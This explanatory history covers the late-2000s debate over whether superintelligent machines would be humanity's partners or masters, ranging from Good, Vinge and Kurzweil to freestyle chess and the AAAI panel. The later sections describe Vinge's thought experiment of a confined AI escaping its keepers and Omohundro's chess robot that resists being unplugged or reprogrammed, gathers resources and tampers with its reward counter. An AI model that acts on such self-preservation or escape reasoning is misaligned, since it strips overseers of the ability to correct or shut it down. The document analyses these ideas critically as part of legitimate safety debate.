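# Superintelligent Machines as Partners or Masters: The Debate of the Late 2000s over Who Would Control Them

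## The question and how it reached the newspapers

Between about 2006 and 2010, computer scientists, writers and futurists, most of them in the United States, argued in newspapers and at conferences about who would be in control once machines became more intelligent than people. Some expected the machines to work alongside people and add to their abilities. Others expected the machines to rule, or their owners to rule everyone else. John Tierney posed the question in a New York Times column published online on 25 August 2008 under the heading "Technology That Outthinks Us: A Partner or a Master?"

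Tierney built the column around a conversation with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, about Vinge's novel *Rainbows End*. The novel is set in San Diego in 2025, according to MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision*. Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence* describes its plot, in which medicine reverses the Alzheimer's disease of an old man from the age of email, who then has to cope with contact lenses connected to the Internet and clothing with GPS. The novel depicts intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human ability by working closely with computers or joining them to the brain. Tierney contrasted this with the prospect of an artificial intelligence that is separate from people and surpasses them. On Tierney's blog, Vinge suggested practical ways to keep people involved, such as chess tournaments open to teams of a person and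 a computer.

The headline simplified Vinge's view. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had described amplifying human intelligence as one way to reach superhuman intelligence, and probably an easier way than building a mind from scratch. He had hoped to show that it was also safer, but was left unsure. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". A machine that was a partner to its user could therefore become everyone else's master through that user.

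### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

A superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all kinds of thinking. The idea that such a machine would set off a chain reaction comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (The paper grew out of talks that Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962.)

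Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. If people could build the first such machine, it should be able to build a better one, which would be a better designer still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. He gave no rate for it, and his argument does not establish whether a round of improvement takes a day or a decade, or whether the gains shrink as the rounds go on.

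Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and that sentence became the standard quotation, usually without its ending. David Wood's blog post *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), written five days after Tierney's column, ends the quotation at the word "make", as does Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007). Vinge had quoted the full sentence in 1993, including its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Whether that condition would hold is the partner-or-master question, and Good passed over it quickly. He wanted such a machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

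Continuing from Good's argument, Vinge wrote that a machine of this kind would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the singularity, because at that point "our old models must be discarded" and people can no longer predict the future. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking earlier of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, but superhuman intelligence was the essential part of Vinge's own concept.

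An intelligence explosion and a singularity are easy to run together, and the newspapers often did. Good's term names a mechanism, machines designing better machines. Vinge's names a limit on foresight, and he listed four ways of reaching it:

- computers that wake up as superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman;
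- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only the first of these begins with a separate thinking machine like those in the films. Vinge expected the explosion to follow whichever came first, since a greater intelligence would create still greater ones. He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

### Three meanings of "master"

Tierney's headline has one word for three different fears, and people in the debate often answered one fear with a reply to another.

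In the first sense, the machine itself rules. Vinge's comparison with rabbits describes this danger, and he thought neither locking such a machine away nor building rules into it would work. Markoff (2009) also used the word in this sense in *The Coming Superbrain*, where he described the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for "friendly" artificial intelligence, an engineering discipline meant to keep future machines "our servants or equals rather than our masters".

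The second fear is that the machines will do exactly as their owners wish, and the owners will rule through them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pressed this point for years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Hibbard answered, in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, "But which of us?" He thought it would be the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. Hibbard (2010) granted in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, an article he submitted to the Times, that intelligent machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans".

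In the third, nobody can decide. The novelist Richard Dooling applied this idea to the financial crisis of autumn 2008 in *The Rise of the Machines*, an op-ed for the Times that the website Edge reprinted. He argued that traders had come to rely on instruments so complex that only computers could work them out. He took his central passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. In it, people drift into dependence on machines, without handing over power or having it seized, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

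The difference matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Perfect obedience would remove the first danger, but it is exactly what a tyrant in the second would want. It would not help with the third, in which the off switch works but using it would do too much harm.

Some readers rejected the third meaning outright. Emanuel Derman, a physicist who had worked as a quantitative analyst on Wall Street, replied to Dooling in a letter to the Times, *Who's the Boss* (2008), that computers "merely count very fast at the behest of their human masters". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made a related complaint well before the crisis, in an essay that Edge published in 2000. He saw "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", a line quoted in Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008), which appeared the November after Dooling's op-ed. On this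 view, somebody always decides, and talk of machines in charge excuses that person from responsibility. Lanier makes a good point about blame, but it does less to answer the worry itself, because a person can be responsible for creating a dependence and still be unable to undo it.

### From Kurzweil's book to the AAAI report

The question had been in print for some time before Tierney's column. The Times had profiled Vinge in 2001, in a piece that mindpixel, in *Vinge and the Singularity*, recommended to readers of the technology site Slashdot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in the journal *Futures* for giving substantial probability to machines outsmarting people within 50 years, and Bostrom, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, answered five commentators on that claim. Between 2005 and 2009 the pace picked up:

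- 2005: Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. He extended the steady doubling of transistors on a chip to technology at large, and put the singularity in 2045.
- May 2006: The first Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, took place. Days before it, Hibbard (2006) urged the organisers to include advocates of regulation. A second Summit followed in September 2007.
- 25 August 2008: Tierney's column went online. It reached print the next day, when the science fiction editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2008), in *Flee, Puny Humans*, passed it on to his readers.
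- 2 September 2008: The Times printed letters in reply. Hibbard, in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his own writings, records his under the heading "Superintelligent machines - partner or master?"
- 12 October 2008: Dooling's op-ed was in the Sunday paper, where Mishra (2008), in *Who said this?*, picked out the Kaczynski passage the same day. Derman's letter is dated 18 October, and a second one from Hibbard, on superintelligent machines and the financial crisis, 19 October.
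- Late October 2008: The Summit met in San Jose. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, reported on it for the Guardian and thought it had the feel of a religious movement.
- 25 February 2009: A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, met in private at Asilomar in California.
- 23 May 2009: John Markoff, a technology reporter at the Times, published "The Coming Superbrain".
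- 15 July 2009: Six of the panel's members presented highlights of its work at an open session in Pasadena, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference.
- 25 July 2009: Markoff's second article, on the panel, appeared. It ran on the front page that Sunday.
- August 2009: The panel's chairs issued their interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

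AAAI cited public discussion as one reason for setting up the panel. Its *Report from the Panel Chairs* lists "Discussion, media, and anxieties about AI" among the reasons for giving the long term more thought. The panel then became news itself, and the coverage was more alarming than the panel had been. Markoff's July 2009 article in The New York Times, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, had a photograph of a robot plugging itself into a wall socket, captioned "Servant now, master later?" Several paragraphs down, it reported that the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". They had worried more about criminals using speech synthesis, lost jobs and robots that kill without a human operator. The interim report recommended telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

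Some computer scientists were irritated by the article. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compared it to bad science fiction. But the same post reports a conversation with David McAllester, a member of the panel, who thought machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. So Markoff had not invented the worry, although his headline attributed it to the scientists as a group.

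### What AI could do in 2008, and what the films added

The machines of 2008 gave little direct support to either side. Their great success was in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. *Computers are smart, giving us a big nudge* (Saletan, 2007) counts two draws and a loss for human champions in three later matches. Machines were weaker at Go, which has far more possible positions. A commenter in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010) describes as a milestone an August 2009 game in which the program Fuego beat a top-ranked professional on even terms, though on a 9-by-9 board instead of the full 19-by-19. Speech recognition and machine translation worked well enough to be products. A robot from the Californian company Willow Garage could open doors and find a socket to recharge itself. An IBM group had simulated 55 million neurons and 442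 billion synapses, about the scale of a rat's cortex, on a supercomputer with 32,768 processors, though its leader called any such simulation a kind of cartoon. Machines mostly could not perceive. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, looked back about five years later in *Intelligence Explosion* and said that researchers' mood had changed mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". No system of 2008 came near doing AI research, the one ability that Good's argument requires.

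Writers had so little to observe that they drew on films. Markoff opened his May article with *Terminator Salvation*, then new in theatres, and its villain Skynet, a military project that becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. Dooling imagined an astronaut pleading with HAL, the computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to open the bank vault doors, and asked whether the Matrix was made of credit default swaps. Markoff's July article also mentioned HAL, reporting that the scientists thought it a long way off. The films made the subject easy to introduce, but they also tilted it towards the first meaning of "master", since a machine in revolt makes a better plot than one working for its owner. In July 2009 a commenter on the forum MetaFilter made a similar point in the thread *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine*, arguing that any loss of control would probably favour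 big business and the military, and that this "doesn't play out as well in an article" as machines run amok.

Hibbard thought the films had distorted the experts' side of the debate too. He wrote in 2010 that AI researchers, faced with a public that had seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, tried to calm its fears by assuring people that humans would stay in control. He was willing to believe them, but he did not find this very comforting given "the history of misery caused by humans".

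## Partnership: people made more intelligent by machines

Vinge and Kurzweil both expected minds far beyond any living person's, and they based their case for partnership on the hope that people would be part of those minds. On this argument, a superintelligence that consisted partly of people would have less reason to rule over them.

"Intelligence amplification" covered at least three arrangements:

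- A person uses a computer as a tool, the way a chess player might consult a program before choosing a move.
- Many people work through a network, and the group together with its machines solves problems that no member could solve.
- A person joins the machine to the brain, so that some of the person's thinking takes place in hardware.

These partnerships differ in how easily a person can back out. Someone who distrusts a program can close it and think unaided. People who leave a network also keep their own judgment, although the network continues without them. But once part of a person's thinking runs in hardware, they may have no separate judgment left to check it with.

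### Vinge's argument

Vinge did not number his premises, but his 1993 essay contains these:

1. If superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will build it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids it only lets others get there first.
2. Any improvement in how people reach information, or pass it on, already adds something to natural intelligence.
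3. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in us, which is why amplification should be the easier road.
4. People who grow into the superhuman intelligence take part in what happens next.

Vinge concluded that research on networks and interfaces deserved to be taken as seriously as AI. As evidence that machines were already amplifying human intelligence, he claimed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He had only what he called conjectural precedent for his claim that this was the easier route, such as the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that mutually beneficial relationships between organisms drive evolution.

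This argument is comforting mostly because people take part, but Vinge defended that idea least. The best he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors, with any injustice "tempered by our knowledge of our roots". A little later he doubted even this, asking what fellow-feeling a mind that keeps growing could have, looking back, with the person it began as. If it had little, the new mind's human origin would do little to protect the people who stayed behind.

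Vinge (2005) made a more modest argument for amplification in a talk for the Accelerating Change conference. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, and proposed amplification as a way to try for a soft one. Thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, many of whom never thought about the singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and the Internet might allow very large numbers of thoughtful people to follow events and give advice. He admitted that none of this would necessarily slow the transition, but thought it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". This seems a better argument than the one about roots, because it assumes only that people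 with good tools understand more than people without them, and nothing about the feelings of a superhuman mind.

### The advice to Tierney's readers

As early as 1993, Vinge proposed decision-support programs that took guidance from the user as well as giving it, and office networks that let a team and its computers work as a single "combination organism". He also discussed direct links to the brain. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

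The suggestions on Tierney's blog in 2008 were closer to everyday life. One of the two that Reason quotes was to admit human-computer teams to chess tournaments, which Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had also proposed. Vinge thought this would make people more comfortable with the idea of symbiosis, and he wondered whether top players would find that such teams had a style unlike that of either people or machines.

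Vinge's other suggestion was about art. He admired the "picture breeding" of the computer artist Karl Sims, in which a program fills a screen with small abstract images, the user picks the ones worth keeping, and the program breeds the next screenful from those. Vinge wrote that in 15 minutes an ordinary person like himself could produce graphics that he found as attractive as the best commercial art. This is one of the clearest examples of partnership in the debate, because the program does nearly all the drawing while the person judges which images are good.

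### Kurzweil's merger

Vinge saw amplifying human intelligence as one way to reach the singularity, while Kurzweil made it part of the definition. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about his 2005 book, Kurzweil described the singularity as an amplification of our intelligence "through our merger with the non-biological form we're creating".

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described the merger of people and machines as a series of steps. Brain scanning improves until scientists have working models of every region of the brain. Engineers use what they learn to build machines that match human intelligence. Meanwhile, robots the size of blood cells enter the body for medical reasons, then the brain, where they connect people to one another and extend their thinking. Each step looks "benign and modest", and people adopt it because it meets a need, as they adopted the cell phone.

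His conclusion about values comes from adding some further premises:

1. A greater intelligence will always find a way around safeguards that a lesser one designed, so no purely technical protection against a hostile AI can work.
2. Strong AI, by which he meant AI at the human level and beyond, will emerge from many separate efforts, and each product must win acceptance in an open market.
3. The resulting intelligence will sit inside our bodies, our brains and our institutions.
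4. It will therefore reflect our values, "because it will be us".

Kurzweil concluded that people should foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that the machines inherit them. He granted that this advice was vague and might fail, but he thought nothing better was available.

The weak step in Kurzweil's argument is from machines being inside us to their sharing our values. He mentioned that patients could already load new software into their neural implants from outside the body. Such software does what its programmers intended, wherever the chip is, and it reflects the patient's values only if the programmers put them there or the patient can choose among programs. The gap is wider in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Human Life Review quotes him expecting nanotechnology to expand our brains "with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", which would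 run on somebody's servers. Kurzweil has nevertheless become more confident, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*.

### Whether the team beats the machine: freestyle chess

Both men assumed that a person and a machine together would outperform the machine alone. If that is wrong, competition will remove the person. Chess is a good test of the assumption because computers overtook people at it early and every game has a result.

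In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled the idea that followed his defeat by Deep Blue: "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" Some of the world's top players tried it at events in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. In 2005, the site Playchess held a larger test, a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Chess sites normally use software to detect players who get help from computers. The prize money attracted several groups of strong grandmasters who each worked with several computers at once, according to a passage by Kasparov reproduced in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010).

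The machines did badly on their own. The chess supercomputer Hydra entered in versions with 16 and 32 processors, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called their elimination the shocker of the event. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. But four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with club-level ratings of 1685 and 1398. They had used three computers and beaten teams of grandmasters on the way.

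Kasparov's famous explanation was that the amateurs were better at steering their computers towards the positions that needed a deep look, so weak players with a good process beat strong players with a worse one. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, repeats this lesson from Kasparov's later book. One tournament is weak evidence for it, and the results of later ones were less clear. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team from the United Arab Emirates won the second with Hydra as its engine (chess-playing program). In June 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing with no human help, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It then finished sixth of ten in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle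 Tournament* (2007) reports that the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won together with his wife Iweta, an international master.

When Vinge gave his advice in August 2008, teams of people and machines had an advantage, but a machine working alone could already finish ahead of most of them.

Tournament results are noisy, and *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* analyzes the moves instead. It used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, each at least 100 moves long. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The computers did well on errors because of one series of matches, which gave them two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90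 minutes plus a few seconds a move. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the teams, but the results still fit a small human contribution better than a large one.

The edge was still there in 2014. The Freestyle Battle of that year brought together 30 invited players, most of them "centaurs", the chess world's name for a person playing with engines. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and unaided engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, which comes to one extra point in every ten games. They scored 20 of those wins with the white pieces, and with Black they got less than half the points. Nickel, who directed the tournament, inferred that their advantage lay mainly in preparing openings. (Many of the "engine" entries came from centaurs who had other plans that evening and left a program to play, so this was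 no controlled experiment.)

Nickel also described the people's work, which was to decide how long to spend on a move, set different engines against each other, choose between moves that an engine rated equal, and aim for positions that a known opponent's engine played badly. Human involvement also had drawbacks, since operating the programs took time, people made clerical mistakes, and an unaided engine could go on calculating during the opponent's turn. In one game Erdogan Günes missed a winning queen move because he trusted his engines, which rated it a draw. His opponent, who was running a different engine, saw the win while Günes was still thinking. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) records that Anson Williams won the event. He had already been a freestyle champion in 2007, which suggests that managing engines was a real and lasting skill.

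### When the human contribution ran out

Correspondence chess players have days to think, and the rules allow them engines, so every serious competitor is a centaur. Edwards (2023), the winner of the 32nd world championship, took a gloomy view in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He had won a strong tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but in the world final he had only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He blamed engines built on neural networks, which had become dominant in the previous two years or so. Before that, he could still out-research his opponents and find moves the programs had missed.

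He thought very slow manoeuvring might be the one resource left to humans. In the final against Sergey Osipov, he spent 37 moves getting Black to push a single pawn. He believed he could force the next push, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

The next championship ended in August 2025, with ten players sharing the title. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one competitor died suddenly.

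These draws do not quite prove that the person adds nothing. They compare one team with another, whereas Nickel had compared teams with unaided engines, and it may be impossible to win at chess against near-perfect defence. But if the person cannot change the result, it is hard to tell whether they are contributing or only watching. In a passage that Collins quotes, Kasparov said "Then, game over" about people competing with machines at chess.

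Centaurs, or teams of people and computers, were still ahead at chess in 2014, so the partnership remained useful for at least 17 years after Deep Blue won in 1997. This is good evidence for Vinge's modest argument of 2005 that amplification keeps people informed during a transition, but poor evidence that partnership can be permanent. Chess is also a narrow test, with a fixed goal, unchanging rules and undisputed results, so it gives little support to Edwards's expectation that accountants, doctors and lawyers will come under the same stress within a decade. People may be able to contribute for longer in work where the goal itself is disputed.

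### Whether merging answers the fear

As a defender of partnership can point out, the correspondence player is still in charge. He decides whether to enter and what counts as winning, and the engine serves that aim, which is what "partner" ought to mean. But supervising something requires some understanding of it. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in May 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, by 14 to 2 in online blitz (very fast chess) after starting each game without one of its knights. A player that much weaker than the engine has no good grounds for overruling its choice of move, even when the decision is formally his.

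By Kurzweil's own figures, merging with machines would make this difficulty worse, though it was supposed to remove it by making the person as capable as the machine. He wrote that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year while the biological kind stays essentially fixed, and that by the 2030s the nonbiological portion "will predominate". If a mind started as two equal halves and the machine half doubled every year for ten years, that half would be about a thousand times the other, and the biological share of the whole would be a tenth of one per cent. This did not trouble Kurzweil, because he defined humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations, so the enlarged mind would still count as human. But his definition leaves open what the biological part would still decide. In correspondence chess, the human share of the work shrank in the same way.

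Merging with machines also does not settle whose values prevail. Hibbard asks, "But which of us?", and *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* adds that the same reasoning would excuse nuclear weapons from regulation, since "us" also built and controls them. Kurzweil could answer that many competing firms would build AI, whereas a few governments hold the bombs. But a market responds to what buyers will pay for, which may differ a good deal from what people value on reflection, and it gives more weight to buyers with more money.

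Vinge's friend Mike Gannis raised the opposite objection, that it would be dangerous for the human part to keep control. Humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", in Vinge's paraphrase, and a machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection, apart from that last part. He thought nobody could ban secret military research on amplification, so he wanted much more of the work done in public. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it, since humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

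That remedy works only if amplification spreads widely. Hibbard feared it would not, because people would use wealth to buy intelligence and then use that intelligence to get more wealth. Kurzweil replied that information technologies halve in price every year, so the rich buy early versions that work badly and everyone else gets good ones about a decade later. He expected that delay to shrink to two or three years. He was broadly right about cell phones, but getting a phone late does little harm. A lead of two or three years in intelligence might give the people who have it enough time to decide whether anyone else gets it.

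## Mastery: why a superintelligent machine might not stay a servant

Vinge and Kurzweil hoped that people would be part of the superintelligence. If it is a separate machine, people need a way to keep it in service, and the simplest proposal is to confine it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon and argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge answered in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

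### Locking the machine up

Vinge based his argument on a thought experiment in which you are locked alone in a house, with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you. He had little doubt that over some years of your own time you would work out how to escape.

A confined machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers has about 1.9 years to think for every minute that passes for them. If they take ten minutes to answer a message, it has 19 years to plan the next one, and if they go home for eight hours, it has about 900 years. Cutting off communication would make the machine useless, so the keepers will leave the link open, and any advice the machine sends is a chance to influence the people who act on it.

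Speed helps the prisoner less than these figures suggest, because it also has to wait 19 years for that answer and can learn how its keepers behave only at their pace. It could spend decades on one message and still be wrong about the person reading it. So the argument is stronger for a machine that has been in use for months, or that already has plenty of data about people, than for one in its first hour of operation.

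Vinge thought speed was the lesser problem. He called a fast but otherwise human-like mind "weak superhumanity", and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years might not produce a single human insight. If people are to the machine as dogs are to people, Drexler's plan fails when somebody examines the results, because the examiner could not recognise a trap.

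He also considered building rules into the machine. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. This argument is less convincing, because buyers also want a machine that reliably does what they ask, and some rules would make it more useful to them.

A bigger gap in the argument about the house is that Vinge gave no reason why a machine would want to get out. He asked his readers to imagine themselves locked inside, and people want to get out of locked houses.

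### Why a chess robot would resist

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to supply that reason. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives". By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and it need not involve any feeling. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He did not care what the goal was, or whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

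His example was a robot that plays chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its only goal is to win as many games as possible, that it wins ten a day, and that it could run for another year. Its owner plans to unplug it tomorrow. If the robot lets this happen, it wins no more games. If it resists and has a one per cent chance of succeeding, it can expect 0.01 × 3,650 = 36.5 more wins. Even without a fear of death, the robot does better by resisting whenever its chance of success is above zero, provided that a failed attempt doesn't reduce its wins.

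The same calculation gives the robot other reasons to act:

- *Keeping its goal.* If the owner wants to reprogram it to play checkers, the reprogrammed robot will win no chess games. By the goal it has now, that is as bad as unplugging it.
- *Gathering resources.* More computing power means better moves. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro's later restatement, adds money for chess books and tutors. It also has the robot spreading copies of itself around, so that losing one matters less.
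- *Improving itself.* A better algorithm pays off in every later game.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a capable machine would look for a way around the ban. For instance, if its designers gave it a revulsion against altering its own code, it might write a second program to do the altered computation. He said that without careful design, a chess-playing robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

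Real programs are messier than this robot, but Omohundro expected them to calculate like it, based on the expected utility theorem from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. On his reading of the theorem, an agent must act as if it maximises the expected value of some such function, or it can lose resources for nothing. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No set of numbers fits these preferences, because Memphis would have to score higher than itself. If that person pays $100 for each move to a preferred city, after three moves they are $300 poorer and back where they started. Omohundro expected that a machine able to inspect itself would find and remove such flaws.

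But the theorem limits only the form of an agent's preferences. A machine that gives its highest score to obeying its owner, or to sitting still, is as consistent as the chess robot. The robot is dangerous because its goal is open-ended, so it will seek more wins for as long as it can run. If its goal were only to win this afternoon's game, it would have a reason to resist its owner during the game but no reason to resist being retired tomorrow.

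Omohundro also described cases in which a machine might change its own goal. It might delete part of its utility function if storing all of it took too many resources. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them, a case he credited to Carl Shulman. A less exotic problem arises if designers tell a chess robot to maximise the register that counts its wins, because it can then increase the number without playing. He compared this to rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres and refused food. Such a robot would be useless at chess, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the register.

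In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to express them mathematically. That description seems fair. Omohundro showed that a very wide range of goals would give a capable machine reasons to resist its owner, but not that the machines people build will have such goals.

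### Intelligence without ambition

The most common objection is that intelligence does not imply ambition. Many brilliant people have no wish to run anything, and the human appetite for power has an evolutionary history that no machine shares. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever enough machine will start to crave power, but it does not answer Omohundro, whose robot would seek power only to win at chess.

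A better objection is that Omohundro assumed the dangerous part by starting from a machine that pursues one goal without limit and takes any action in the world that helps. An ordinary chess program only searches through positions on a board, and it doesn't consider how to stop its owner from closing the laptop. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, takes his paper to be about "AIs of the kind we already have", and on that reading the paper is wrong about chess programs. But Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, and his argument requires a machine that can predict how its actions will affect its own future. The disagreement is then about whether people will build machines with long-term goals and the freedom to act on them. They have commercial reasons to do so, since a machine that can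 run a business is worth more than one that can only answer questions about it.

Engineers replied that they could always pull the plug. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained why a chess robot would resist being unplugged. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

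The nephew was right about the robot's motive, but the audience may have been thinking about whether it would succeed. A robot with every reason to stay on can still be switched off if it does not know where the plug is or cannot stop someone from pulling it. To prevent that, the machine must be good at things other than chess, such as predicting what its owner will do, persuading people and getting into other computers.

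### Human motives and other motives

Sceptics also complained that people who feared machines were projecting human motives onto them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a serious mistake and took the criticism further than most sceptics did. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) recalled the pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether a giant insect would too.

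He cited a psychology experiment by Barrett and Keil as evidence that people do this without noticing. Their subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once, but when retelling stories about him, they described him as being in one place and doing one task after another. Other subjects heard the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also made the computer too human, though to a lesser degree.

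Yudkowsky thought this ruled out comforting guesses as much as frightening ones. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, so nobody can assume that a machine will be cruel, or that it will grow kinder as it gets wiser. He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for jumping from what a machine could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would need a reason to. Another of his examples was the popular argument that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, which leaves out why the AI would decide to do so.

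Omohundro made a prediction about nearly all advanced machines. Yudkowsky warned against such generalisations, but he reasoned in the same way on one point. People often told him that no machine could be reliably friendly, because it could rewrite its own code. He replied that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. A machine that judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has will usually reject the change. This protects everyone if its designers got the goals right, but it also preserves any mistakes they made, so Yudkowsky wanted the work he called Friendly AI finished before any machine became powerful.

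Yudkowsky also says in the chapter that people underestimate the power of intelligence because the word makes them think of professors instead of the human species. People say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans had no claws or armour worth mentioning, but they beat lions and wolves by inventing a different kind of fight.

This is a good answer to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as clever but powerless. But inventing guns took a very large number of people a very long time. At the end of 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about how quickly a single machine could do something comparable.

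### Could one project pull ahead of all the others?

Yudkowsky's chapter compares an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor. Workers in Chicago in 1942 stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly more than one other. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 more, a single improvement produces about 1,700 before the process stops. At 1.0006, the expected number is infinite. The developers might notice little difference between those two machines until it was too late. If one project passed the threshold well before the others, its machine's goals would determine what happened to everyone.

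Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one project could get so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of readers followed the debate.

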